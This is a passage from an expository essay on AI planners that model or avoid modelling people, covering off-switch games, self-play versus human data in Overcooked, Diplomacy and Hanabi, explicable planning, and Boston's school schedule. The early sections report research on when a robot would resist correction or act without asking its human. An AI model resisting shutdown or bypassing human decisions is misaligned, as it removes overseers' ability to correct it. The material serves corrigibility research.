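To decide whether to ask, the robot needs to know how closely a person's answers follow the plan's real value, as well as how likely the person is to say yes. In the example, a rational human says yes 60% of the time, and waiting for the answer yields 6. If the human instead says yes at random 60% of the time, waiting yields only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 the robot would get by acting without asking. An acceptance model would output 0.6 for both people, even though asking is worthwhile only with the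 first.

The result depends on several other assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three: that the game happens once, that the human is rational, and that asking for feedback carries no penalty. Small changes to any of these can make the robot resist correction. In the numerical example, a penalty of 1 for using the human's attention would lower the error rate the robot tolerates from 0.4 to 0.3. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

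Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises two more basic objections. An AI agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not learn what people actually prefer. The second applies whenever what people accept differs from what they would endorse on reflection, because a hurried yes is weak evidence of what the person would think after looking into the plan.

In *New paper*, a post introducing a reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, called for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works properly. This safeguard would depend on less than the off-switch result, which requires the robot's whole set of beliefs about human preferences to be sound. A robot with bad enough beliefs would have no reason to wait for a human's decision.

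### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human has all the relevant information that the robot has. This is rarely true of a city council and its transit planner. The planner may have a better traffic forecast, while the council may know more about the neighbourhood.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) allows for this kind of difference. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

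| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The assistant can raise the average to 7/4 by running old code without asking, since the worst outcome there is −1, and asking only about new code, which could crash the machine. So an assistant should sometimes act without asking, even when it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational.

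Giving the person more information can lead the best assistant to ask them less often. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always let them decide. If they see the full number, the best assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person makes fewer of the decisions.

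Better communication can also make the assistant defer less if it can convey only a limited amount. If it can pass on everything it has observed, however, at least one of its best policies leaves every decision to the person. The transit planner would then have to give the council the forecasts behind a proposal along with the proposal. This result assumes that the person is rational and that giving feedback takes no time or effort, and a real council might not have time to read the forecasts.

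### Plans that people only partly follow

Even if the council approves a plan, the city may not carry out all of it. Suppose the plan is to close an old bus route and then open a tram line. Doing both is worth 100. Closing the bus route but never opening the tram line is worth −100, because passengers lose their service. Doing neither is worth 20.

Let θ be the chance that the city follows each step, independently of the other. Recommending the scheme then yields on average

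100·θ² − 100·θ·(1 − θ) + 20·(1 − θ)

When θ is 0.5, the average is 10, which is worse than recommending nothing. The advice is better than recommending nothing only if θ is above 0.6. The average is lowest, at 2, when θ is 0.3. As θ falls below that, the city becomes less likely to take even the first step, so the advice does less harm.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to adjust recommendations for this problem, using the mixture of recommended and existing behaviour described earlier. They prove that advice chosen with the correct θ never does worse on average than existing practice, and that its results never get worse as adherence rises. If people follow each recommendation with a probability of at least θ, the same advice also gives the best result under the worst possible pattern of departures. A cautious planner can therefore use a lower bound on adherence instead of predicting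 each departure.

They also show that the best advice changes in jumps. When adherence is close enough to complete, the ordinary recommendation is still best. In the bus and tram example, the planner should recommend both steps when θ is above 0.6 and leave things alone below that.

In one of their simulations, a machine wears out over time. With full adherence, the best policy is to start repairs at the fifth of eight stages of wear, but the operator's habit is never to repair it. Ignoring partial adherence does not reduce the return if the adherence level θ is at least 0.88. At lower levels, it can lose up to 13.34% of the achievable return. If the operator's habit is instead to repair the machine once it has broken down, the loss reaches only about 4% at low adherence. How much a planner gains from modelling adherence thus depends on both how often people depart from the plan and what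 they do instead.

The best advice also depends on when people decide whether to follow it. If the city chose at the outset either to follow the whole scheme or to ignore it, with equal probability, it couldn't get stuck halfway, and recommending the scheme would yield 60 on average. Adherence also doesn't affect the best advice for separate decisions, such as treating a series of unrelated patients, because following one recommendation doesn't leave anyone dependent on the next.

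When the steps depend on each other, the planner might first ask whether the city would follow through. With θ at 0.5, there is a 0.25 chance that the city would take both steps. If the city could reliably say in advance whether it would, the planner would recommend the scheme only when the answer was yes and get 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 on average, twice what it gets by recommending nothing. But the city would have to predict its own behaviour, and officials who intend to open the tram line may not know whether the money will still be available.

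## What a planner loses if it cannot model people

A planner that cannot model people loses more than the ability to estimate how a city will vote. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on systems without human models, but they concede four difficulties with this approach.

One difficulty with a planner that cannot model people is finding a use for it. It might solve a problem that has nothing to do with people, such as proving theorems or assembling materials atom by atom, but its owners would still have to turn the solutions into something people want. Other tasks, such as designing mass transit, can themselves give the system information about people. Another difficulty is specifying the goal. When engineers write out a goal in full, they usually omit things they care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct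 goal without modelling the person who made it. Finally, the system has to compete with others that do model people. Those systems may benefit from copying some human ways of thinking, which may be hard to copy without also copying information about what people prefer.

The three transit schemes show the difficulty with specification. An engineer who noticed that plan A's score ignores the neighbourhood in its path could subtract one point for each demolished home. If the line would destroy 40 homes, A would fall from 100 to 60, below B's 70. But the next scheme might run through a cemetery, and the engineer would have to think of that too. The planner can do without a model of people only to the extent that somebody else has anticipated what the residents value.

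### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger's STEM AI (2020) is a proposal to limit the tasks instead. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The hope is that a system without detailed models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick its overseers.

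A planner that cannot model people could still be very valuable, for example by helping to cure major diseases. But it could not work on making other AI systems do what people want, because that would require it to think about people. It might therefore speed up the development of powerful technology, including more powerful AI, without making any of it safer. Even if the planner considers only its permitted problems, it could still create other models that consider more.

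How much a planner loses if it cannot model people depends on the task. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. People's opinions don't affect how a protein folds, so a ban on human models would have almost no effect on the predictions, though somebody would still have to decide which proteins are worth studying.

Only some parts of transit design require a model of people. A planner can work out how sharply a tram can turn or how much power a line needs without knowing anything about people. It can also choose routes if somebody gives it a fixed table of the trips people make, but the table will be wrong wherever a new route changes how they travel, which is why the transit models described earlier predict riders' choices. The table also wouldn't help the planner predict the vote.

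The result of a negotiation depends largely on the other side's answer. Suppose the city needs a strip of farmland that is worth 100 to it, and the owner will sell for 60 or more. A planner that knows this can offer 60 and gain 40. A planner that knows nothing about the owner might treat every minimum price from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Its best single offer is then 50, which the owner refuses. It could then offer more, but an owner who expects a better second offer has a reason to refuse the first.

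### Why self-play can fail with people

A planner can learn without any information about people by practising with copies of itself. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads towards a strategy that will not lose on average in a balanced game, whoever the opponent is. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that self-play has no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation.

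Competition and cooperation differ partly in how the other player's mistakes affect the machine. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the machine expects its opponent to make the best reply, which would give the machine a reward of 3. If the opponent makes a mistake, the machine gets 7. In the cooperative game, the machine expects its partner to help it reach 8, but it gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

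Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, because there may be several good ways to do the same thing. Suppose a driverless tram chooses whether to open its front or rear door, and a passenger chooses which door to stand at, without either seeing the other's choice. A match is worth 10 and a mismatch 0. During self-play, the passenger is a copy of the tram's program, so the two can settle on either door and score perfectly. Which door they settle on depends on chance early in training. In the real city, 90% of passengers stand at the front, and each passenger always stands in the same place.

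| Tram's rule | Average score with its own copy | Average score with real passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the front | 10 | 9 |
| Always open the rear | 10 | 1 |
| Open the front on the first day, then wherever this passenger last stood | 10 | 9.95 |

In the last row, the tram is assumed to meet each passenger on 20 mornings. The training scores are identical, so the engineers can't use them to tell which rule will work in the city.

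More training wouldn't help. If a match at the rear door were worth 11 because opening it was slightly more efficient, a well-trained pair of copies would be more likely to settle on the rear, and the tram would average only 1.1 with real passengers. Bakhtin and colleagues argue more generally that, even with infinite computing power, self-play can fall short when a program has to deal with people. Their clearest example is language, since programs that invent their own signals would almost certainly not arrive at English.

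The tram can avoid this problem if it is given the city's habit beforehand or adapts to each passenger's behavior. A tram that copies each passenger's last position averages 9.55 over the 20 mornings, even if it starts with the wrong door. Researchers have tried both methods with real people.

### Overcooked with a human model

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Both chefs receive the same reward. The researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained networks to imitate the players. They then trained one agent to earn as much reward as possible with one of these networks as its partner. The agents it was compared with learned by self-play or in a small population of other learning agents.

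In the main test, 60 people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as its best rival in the other two. In some cases, the agent and its human partner did significantly better than two people playing together.

The self-play agents failed much as the tram did. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if traffic would go round in only one direction, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

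The advantage of the human model was smaller with people than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. The researchers removed many games in which people didn't try to cooperate and seemed to be testing the agent. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), although the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant.

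A wrong human model can also do harm. In simulation, a search-based planner performed well when Carroll and colleagues gave it an exact model of its partner. When they gave it a model that imitated play from a different set of human games, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both players always chose their most likely action in this test, which made the loops harder to escape.

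### Good partners without human data

The imitation player was more erratic than a self-play agent, so an agent that trained with it might have done well only because it had seen more situations, whether or not the imitation resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but accepted that training that was varied enough might recover most of the lost performance.

Two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed that training an agent with varied partners could work better than training it with a simple human model. In their method, fictitious co-play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents could settle on different habits, and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 versions, which no longer changed, so it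 had to adapt to them.

The researchers had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than any others (p < 0.001). People also preferred it to every other agent, including one trained with an imitation of human players.

The agent did much better when it had practised with unskilled partners. Paired with an imitation of a human player, it delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners. With a completely untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

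However, the defeated human model was weak. Strouse and colleagues trained it on half the data from five recorded games per kitchen, so a better model might have narrowed the gap. They suggest that a mixture of varied and human-like partners could produce even stronger agents. They also used some human data outside training, because they chose agents for the human study partly by testing them with an imitation of human players.

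Their result also doesn't show that an agent can work well with people without a model of them. An agent that notices which way its partner is heading and adjusts is probably predicting the partner's behaviour, even if it learned to do so from machines. In the tram example, the record of where a passenger last stood is a very small model of a person, which the tram acquires after training.

But the agent did lack information about what people want. Fictitious co-play needs a known and fixed reward, and Strouse and colleagues warn that it may produce poor partners if that reward doesn't match how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where a person dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent ignores this and adds onions, which produces mixed soups that nobody ordered. The paper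 suggests including practice partners with different preferences, even when the game's score doesn't reward those preferences. Engineers would then have to guess which preferences real people might have. This failure is closer to plan A than the collisions are, because the agent's measure of success omits something the person cares about.

Later researchers looked for better ways to generate variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which trains practice partners to do badly with one another so that each adopts a different convention. It also has a safeguard against partners that simply sabotage the game. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the CoMeDi agent was the only one of four to beat the average of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). In 2,349 of the 5,000 relevant situations it met during these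 games, the play matched one of the conventions with a probability above 50%.

Other work combines this variety with information about people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a model that generates practice partners. The model learns first from simulated players and can then learn from limited human data. *CooT* (2025) trains agents to adapt to an unfamiliar partner during play.

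### Diplomacy with and without human games

Overcooked kitchens are small, and 32 agents may cover most of the ways to share one. Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, allows many more conventions. The players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and issue their orders simultaneously. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, but they still need allies. An order to support another player's attack must match that attack exactly, so both players must independently expect the same division of work.

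In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, with no allies to coordinate with, DORA averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck.

DORA did much worse in the full game, where equally good players would each average about 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an older agent that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%. Yet one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly with each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. Each had apparently learned to play well by its own conventions, which even another run of the same training did not reproduce.

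The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but its training included a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make. In simplified form, each player maximises

u(π) − λ·D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, u is its expected result, and τ is the policy of a network that imitates human players. D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much that departure counts.

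Suppose one move has an expected score of 0.30 but people choose it only 5% of the time, while another has an expected score of 0.25 and people choose it 60% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the player picks the second move about seven times as often as the first, but with λ at 0.01, it picks the first about twelve times as often as the second. When Diplodocus searches for a move, it models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, so it expects them to behave fairly like people. It then uses a very low λ for its own move, which leads it to choose a strong reply.

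The researchers tested four agents with 62 people in 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. The people knew that a machine was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for unlikely human moves | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker minimum penalty | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Best reply to an imitation of human players | 23% ± 4% |
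| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% |

The margins are one standard error. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The three agents with human models are too close to rank. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

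The findings from the two games don't conflict. Varied practice partners can replace human data where there are few ways to cooperate, but Strouse and colleagues expected that more complex games might need an unrealistically large number of partners. As of 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues knew of no such method that had proved competitive with people in a large cooperative setting. A public consultation on a tram line would allow far more kinds of response than either game, so it is a poor candidate for planning without human data.

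### Hanabi and the partners people prefer

A planner that depends on acceptance has to account for whether people want to work with it, as well as how well they do together. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Self-play agents sometimes develop private codes for these hints. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair of agents that used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

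A 2021 study by Siu and colleagues compared learned agents with rule-based ones, whose conventions programmers write by hand. Bakhtin and colleagues cite it among their evidence that simple self-play performs poorly with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that learned agents had moved slightly ahead of rule-based ones by about that time, but that people still regarded the rule-based agents as better teammates. The best rule-based agents used an explicit model of the human player and averaged 15 points with people, while pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

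By 2025 the preference for rule-based partners no longer held in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. They rated each agent on performance and teamwork. Some learned agents did better than the rule-based ones, and agents based on off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. Bakhtin and colleagues list off-belief learning among the methods that use no human data.

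So an agent doesn't have to learn from people for people to like it, but its builders could not have relied on its scores to know this. The 2025 results tend to contradict the assumption that people will prefer agents that score well when playing with agents trained by other methods. Strouse and colleagues found a similar gap in Overcooked, which a planner judged only by results would have missed. People significantly preferred the agent that had practised with a human model to the one from a population of learning agents (p = 0.003), although both delivered about as many soups with people.

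Testing with people is expensive, which has slowed this research. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer imitation players as cheaper test partners for Hanabi agents. They also released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that need little data. They still describe smooth coordination between people and AI as a significant open challenge. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses data from 409 people to develop two questionnaires on what people think of their partners. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

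### Removing a human model after training

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest preventing human models from forming. They think a system trained in virtual environments would be much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. Language models are trained on human text, so an engineer who wanted a language-based planner without a human model would have to filter that text or change the model after training.

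Information about people would be hard to filter thoroughly out of the training text. An engineer could remove novels and conversations, but a building code also contains information about people, such as how much noise they tolerate and how steep a stair they can climb. Removing all such material would leave much less text for learning general reasoning. The world-model theorem also implies that later training on long tasks that depend on people's answers could restore much of what the filter removed.

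The Diplomacy experiments give some evidence that further training can erode a model of people even when nobody intends it. One agent, DNVI, began by imitating human players and then kept learning by self-play. As this training went on, its favourite moves matched human moves less often. It scored 15% against a mixed population of agents, compared with 20% for a version whose training limited the drift from human conventions.

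This comparison doesn't show that the network had lost its information about how people play. The researchers measured how often the agent's most likely move matched a person's, and a network could retain that information without using it to choose its most likely move. Game-playing networks are also much narrower than language models, in which knowledge of people may be mixed up with ordinary reading comprehension.

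An engineer could also try to disable a language model's theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, by disturbing the parameters that seem to support it. If the model could then no longer answer questions about mistaken beliefs in stories, it might still predict a vote from past results alone. If it also became worse at other tasks, those tasks might depend on the same parameters, or the disturbance might have been too crude. To find out which, the engineer would need to disturb other parameters to the same degree and compare the damage. The engineer should also check how quickly the model regained the ability with a little more training.

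Kumar and Garrabrant think designers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it isn't. They therefore recommend settling the question early in a system's design.

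## Explicit models of what people expect, tested on people

Human-aware planning is a branch of AI research that gives the planner an explicit model of people. Much of the work comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group's planners keep two models of the same task, their own and a model of what an observer believes about it, such as which actions are possible and how much each one costs.

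*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driverless car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These may be the best moves for the car, because it senses and steers better than a person. But a passenger who assumes the car has ordinary driving abilities may find them reckless.

The model of the observer is explicit, but it predicts what people expect rather than what they will accept. A passenger might accept a ride that surprises her or refuse one that goes as she expected. She might also accept a plan she doesn't understand, which might then go badly. So in each study it helps to ask separately whether people accepted the plan, whether they understood it, and how it turned out.

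### Plans that match expectations

A planner can avoid surprising people by choosing an explicable plan, which trades cost against distance from the plan the observer expects:

π* = argmin [ c(π) + δ(π, π_H) ]

Here π is any plan that reaches the goal in the planner's own model, c(π) is its cost, π_H is the plan the observer expects, and δ measures how far apart the two plans are. The planner still needs its own model, because the expected plan may be impossible or have far too high a cost.

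Suppose a driverless shuttle has to get from its depot to a hospital, and a dispatcher follows it on an outdated map. The times in this example are invented.

| Route | Minutes on the dispatcher's map | Minutes on the shuttle's map |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 8 | closed |
| Market Street | 10 | 15 |
| Ring road | 12 | 12 |
| Station Road | 14 | 17 |

The dispatcher expects the shuttle to use the bridge. A route's distance is how many minutes longer than the bridge it looks on the dispatcher's map, and its score is its actual travel time in minutes plus that distance. The ring road scores 12 + 4 = 16, Market Street 15 + 2 = 17 and Station Road 17 + 6 = 23, so the shuttle takes the ring road, which has the lowest score. If the engineers double the weight on distance, the ring road scores 20 and Market Street 19, so the shuttle takes Market Street. The dispatcher is less surprised, but the passengers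 arrive three minutes later. The dispatcher also still believes the bridge is open, which shows that explicable planning can make a plan easier to accept without improving anyone's understanding of it.

Kulkarni and colleagues measured distance more generally, by comparing the actions in the two plans, the links where one action makes the next one possible, and the sequence of situations each plan passes through. The first measure ignores order, so it gives the same result whether a car signals before changing lanes or afterwards. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts from the three distances how people would rate the plan.

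The researchers showed simulations of 40 driving plans to 20 licensed drivers, who marked each of the car's actions as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that drivers found explicable. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the observer's model from the majority answers. They left out two questions on which the drivers split almost evenly: whether the car should signal whenever it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, and whether it must always move over for a parked emergency vehicle. Leaving them out is a sensible way to get one model from 20 people, but the model can't represent cases where any choice would surprise many of them.

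The fitted model accounted for about 90% of the variation in the ratings. In a further test on 13 new driving problems, people rated the explicable plan higher than the optimal plan it was compared with every time. The explicable plan was suboptimal in seven of the problems. In the other six, both plans were optimal, so an ordinary planner could have found the explicable one but would not have favored it.

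A second study used a robot that delivers drinks and electronic devices in an office. The most efficient plan was often to carry a cup and a device on the same tray, but people preferred separate trips. Nine people rated plans for eight new deliveries and again gave higher scores to the explicable ones. All the explicable plans were less efficient because they required extra trips.

Kulkarni and colleagues describe such extra costs as what a robot incurs to be explicable, but in the office example some of the extra cost may not be real. People expected separate trips because a cup might tip over onto the electronics, and the robot's cost measure left that risk out. If spills are common enough, separate trips have the lower total cost once spills are counted. This resembles plan A in the transit example, where the residents' objection pointed to something missing from the planner's score.

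Both studies measured how well plans matched people's expectations. The raters watched simulations or looked at pictures but didn't have to ride in the car or trust the robot with their own laptop, so we don't know how many would have accepted the plans.

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier method that doesn't require engineers to write down everything the observer believes. It assumes that people make sense of a plan by connecting each action with some larger task. The researchers collected people's labels for the actions in example plans, trained a model to imitate the labelling, and used it to score new plans. But when a plan scores badly, the engineers don't learn which belief caused the problem.

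### Explaining a plan by correcting the observer

The shuttle could also take the ring road and explain why. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the observer's model. Their search for the smallest sufficient set works as follows:

1. Write both models as lists of separate facts. These include the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs.
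2. List the facts on which the two models differ.
3. Starting from the observer's model, change one of these facts to match the planner's model. Then work out the best plan in the corrected model.
4. Keep trying sets of corrections, smaller ones before larger ones, until the planner's plan is the best one in the corrected model.

In the shuttle example, suppose the maps differ in four ways. The bridge is closed, and roadworks add 5 minutes to Market Street. On Station Road, a new shortcut saves 5 minutes but roadworks add 8.

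With no corrections, the dispatcher prefers the bridge. No single correction makes the shuttle's route, the ring road, look best. If the dispatcher learns only that the bridge is closed, Market Street looks best at 10 minutes, and each of the other three corrections leaves the bridge in first place. The search then tries pairs. Once the dispatcher knows about the bridge closure and the roadworks on Market Street, the ring road looks best at 12 minutes, compared with 14 for Station Road and 15 for Market Street, so the search stops with these two corrections.

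Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. It leaves out the changes on Station Road, because the dispatcher doesn't need them to see that the ring road is best. They compare it with three alternatives:

- **A model patch** gives every difference, which here means all four. It is easy to compute but may be far too long.
- **A plan patch** gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan. The two maps agree about the ring road, so this explanation would be empty, and the dispatcher would still wonder why the shuttle had avoided the bridge.
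- **A minimally monotonic explanation** is the shortest one that later corrections can't undo. If the dispatcher later heard about the short cut on Station Road, that route would seem to take only 9 minutes and the ring road would look like a mistake. Mentioning the Station Road roadworks at the start, as a third correction, prevents this.

The number of possible sets doubles with each additional difference, from 16 for four differences to more than a million for 20. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore start their search with corrections to actions that appear in the planner's plan or in the one the observer prefers.

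Fetch, a real robot used to illustrate the method, must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. Somebody who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive to the destination and put the block down. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. Tucking the arm also lowers the robot's body, but the person doesn't need to know that to understand the extra step.

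The method assumes that the planner already has the observer's model and that the observer plans as well as the machine. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the first assumption. The robot offers an explanation, the person evaluates it, and the robot uses the reply to work out what the person believes before trying again. The original search also treats the corrections as an unordered set, although a person hears them one after another. *Order Matters* (2020) develops explanations that account for the order of the corrections.

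A more serious limitation is that the search can only move the observer's model towards the planner's. This helps guard against lying, because it rules out explanations that the planner's own model contradicts, but it offers no protection when the planner is wrong. The list of facts includes goals, so if residents want to keep their neighbourhood and the transit planner's model lacks that goal, the search would count this as a difference it could remove. Residents who accepted the correction would then agree that plan A was best. Chakraborti and colleagues do let the person argue back and have the planner's model changed, but they leave this to a later conversation.

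### What people did with the explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) then tested the method on people in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In a mock rescue operation, a robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside has an out-of-date map. Rubble may have blocked some paths, and others may have opened.

In the first study, students played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve students were told only to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. Ten others were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce the explanations the theory recommends, but these students generally did so only when asked to be brief. The maps were small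 and there was no time limit, which may have made complete lists seem harmless.

The students were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the costs of the chosen route and its alternatives. Others left out a correction when the commander could have worked it out by watching the robot. For example, a commander who has just seen the robot drive down a corridor doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear. The formal method included neither kind of reasoning.

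In the second study, 27 people took the commander's role and judged whether the robot's plans on 12 maps were the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although the game contained none.

People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. These results are mainly about understanding. Participants didn't choose whether the robot should go ahead, and no real rescue was at stake. The accuracy figures cover only people who had asked for an explanation, so they don't show how much the explanations improved accuracy.

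The experiment also measured the trade-off between explaining a plan and changing it:

| Type of plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the commander's map | 16 | none |

In this setting, two or three corrections saved the robot a lot of work, because plans that completely matched the commander's expectations required almost three times as much.

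People asked for an explanation much less often when a plan was already the best on their own map than when it wasn't, but they still asked about a third of the time. In theory, they should not have needed one. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that they asked because the scoring rewarded caution, and because people aren't perfect planners and may not have noticed that the plan was the best.

The scoring alone could explain a lot of it. If an explanation would make a participant certain of the answer, asking yields 45 points. Answering immediately with a probability p of being right yields 50p − 20(1 − p) on average, which is below 45 unless p is at least 0.93. Somebody who was 90% sure should have asked, even without the threat of losing 400 points. As with the choice between predicting and asking, the planner needs to know how sure people are as well as what they believe.

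Participants also tended to fall into two groups, one that asked for explanations very readily and one that seldom did. A planner fitted to the average would suit neither group well, and the researchers recommend learning each person's preference during the interaction.

### Boston's school start times

The participants in the rescue game had no personal stake in the robot's route, whereas in Boston a planner's output would have changed the daily routine of families across the city. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed a routing algorithm that took 50 of the city's school buses off the road. The next problem was to set each school's start time, which affects which buses can serve it. According to UVA Darden, the business school where one of the researchers now works, the school committee approved the new schedule unanimously in 2017, but parents, community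 groups and city councillors objected so strongly that the district shelved it two weeks later.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the optimiser accounted for disabled students who needed wheelchair-friendly buses and students who needed to be picked up at home. It favoured later starts for high schools, because teenagers need the sleep, and followed the district's guidelines on reducing the gap in start times between white and minority students. The whole system was also expected to cut bus travel by up to a million miles a year.

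None of these items predicts how a family will react when its own school's start time changes. Boston hadn't changed its start times in decades, so many families would have arranged jobs, childcare and activities around them. A schedule could do well on buses, sleep and fairness while forcing many parents to redo those arrangements. The planners could have measured some of this disruption without modelling anyone's opinions, for example by multiplying each school's change in minutes by its number of pupils and adding up the results. But that measure would treat a family that can easily adjust the same as one that can't.

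The case also shows that it matters whose acceptance a planner predicts. A perfect model of the school committee would have correctly given the schedule a very high chance of approval, but it would not have helped the district predict whether the schedule would survive the parents' reaction.

It is harder to say whether the parents misunderstood the plan. The MIT professor Dimitris Bertsimas, as quoted by K-12 Dive, thought it was hard for people to see the big picture when their own children lost out. But a parent can understand the benefits to the city and still object to an earlier start for a young child. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) suggests that people learned something from the proposal. Few parents had thought before about how high school start times affect teenagers' sleep. The algorithm made the choices stark, but it also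 fuelled the conflict. Understanding a trade-off better can make people less willing to accept it if they discover that they would lose out.

No school ever used the schedule, so we can't judge its outcome. The researchers kept working on Boston's bus routes, where their plans did go into use.

Some critics cared more about changing the process than improving the prediction. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts asked him to co-sign an article calling on policymakers to be more democratic about using algorithms for such decisions. On this view, the district should have involved residents before it finished the schedule.

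### Choosing among schedules in San Francisco

Some of the same researchers tried again in San Francisco, where the school district had to comply with a new California law requiring middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. The district had 133 schools with as many as 18 different start times.

Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston project, told UVA Darden that good optimisation had mattered there, but that it was more important to let people who know the school system explore what is possible. He and his colleagues therefore looked for schedules that were good enough rather than the best. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good options, and officials could tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add their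 own requirements and see the best schedules that met them.

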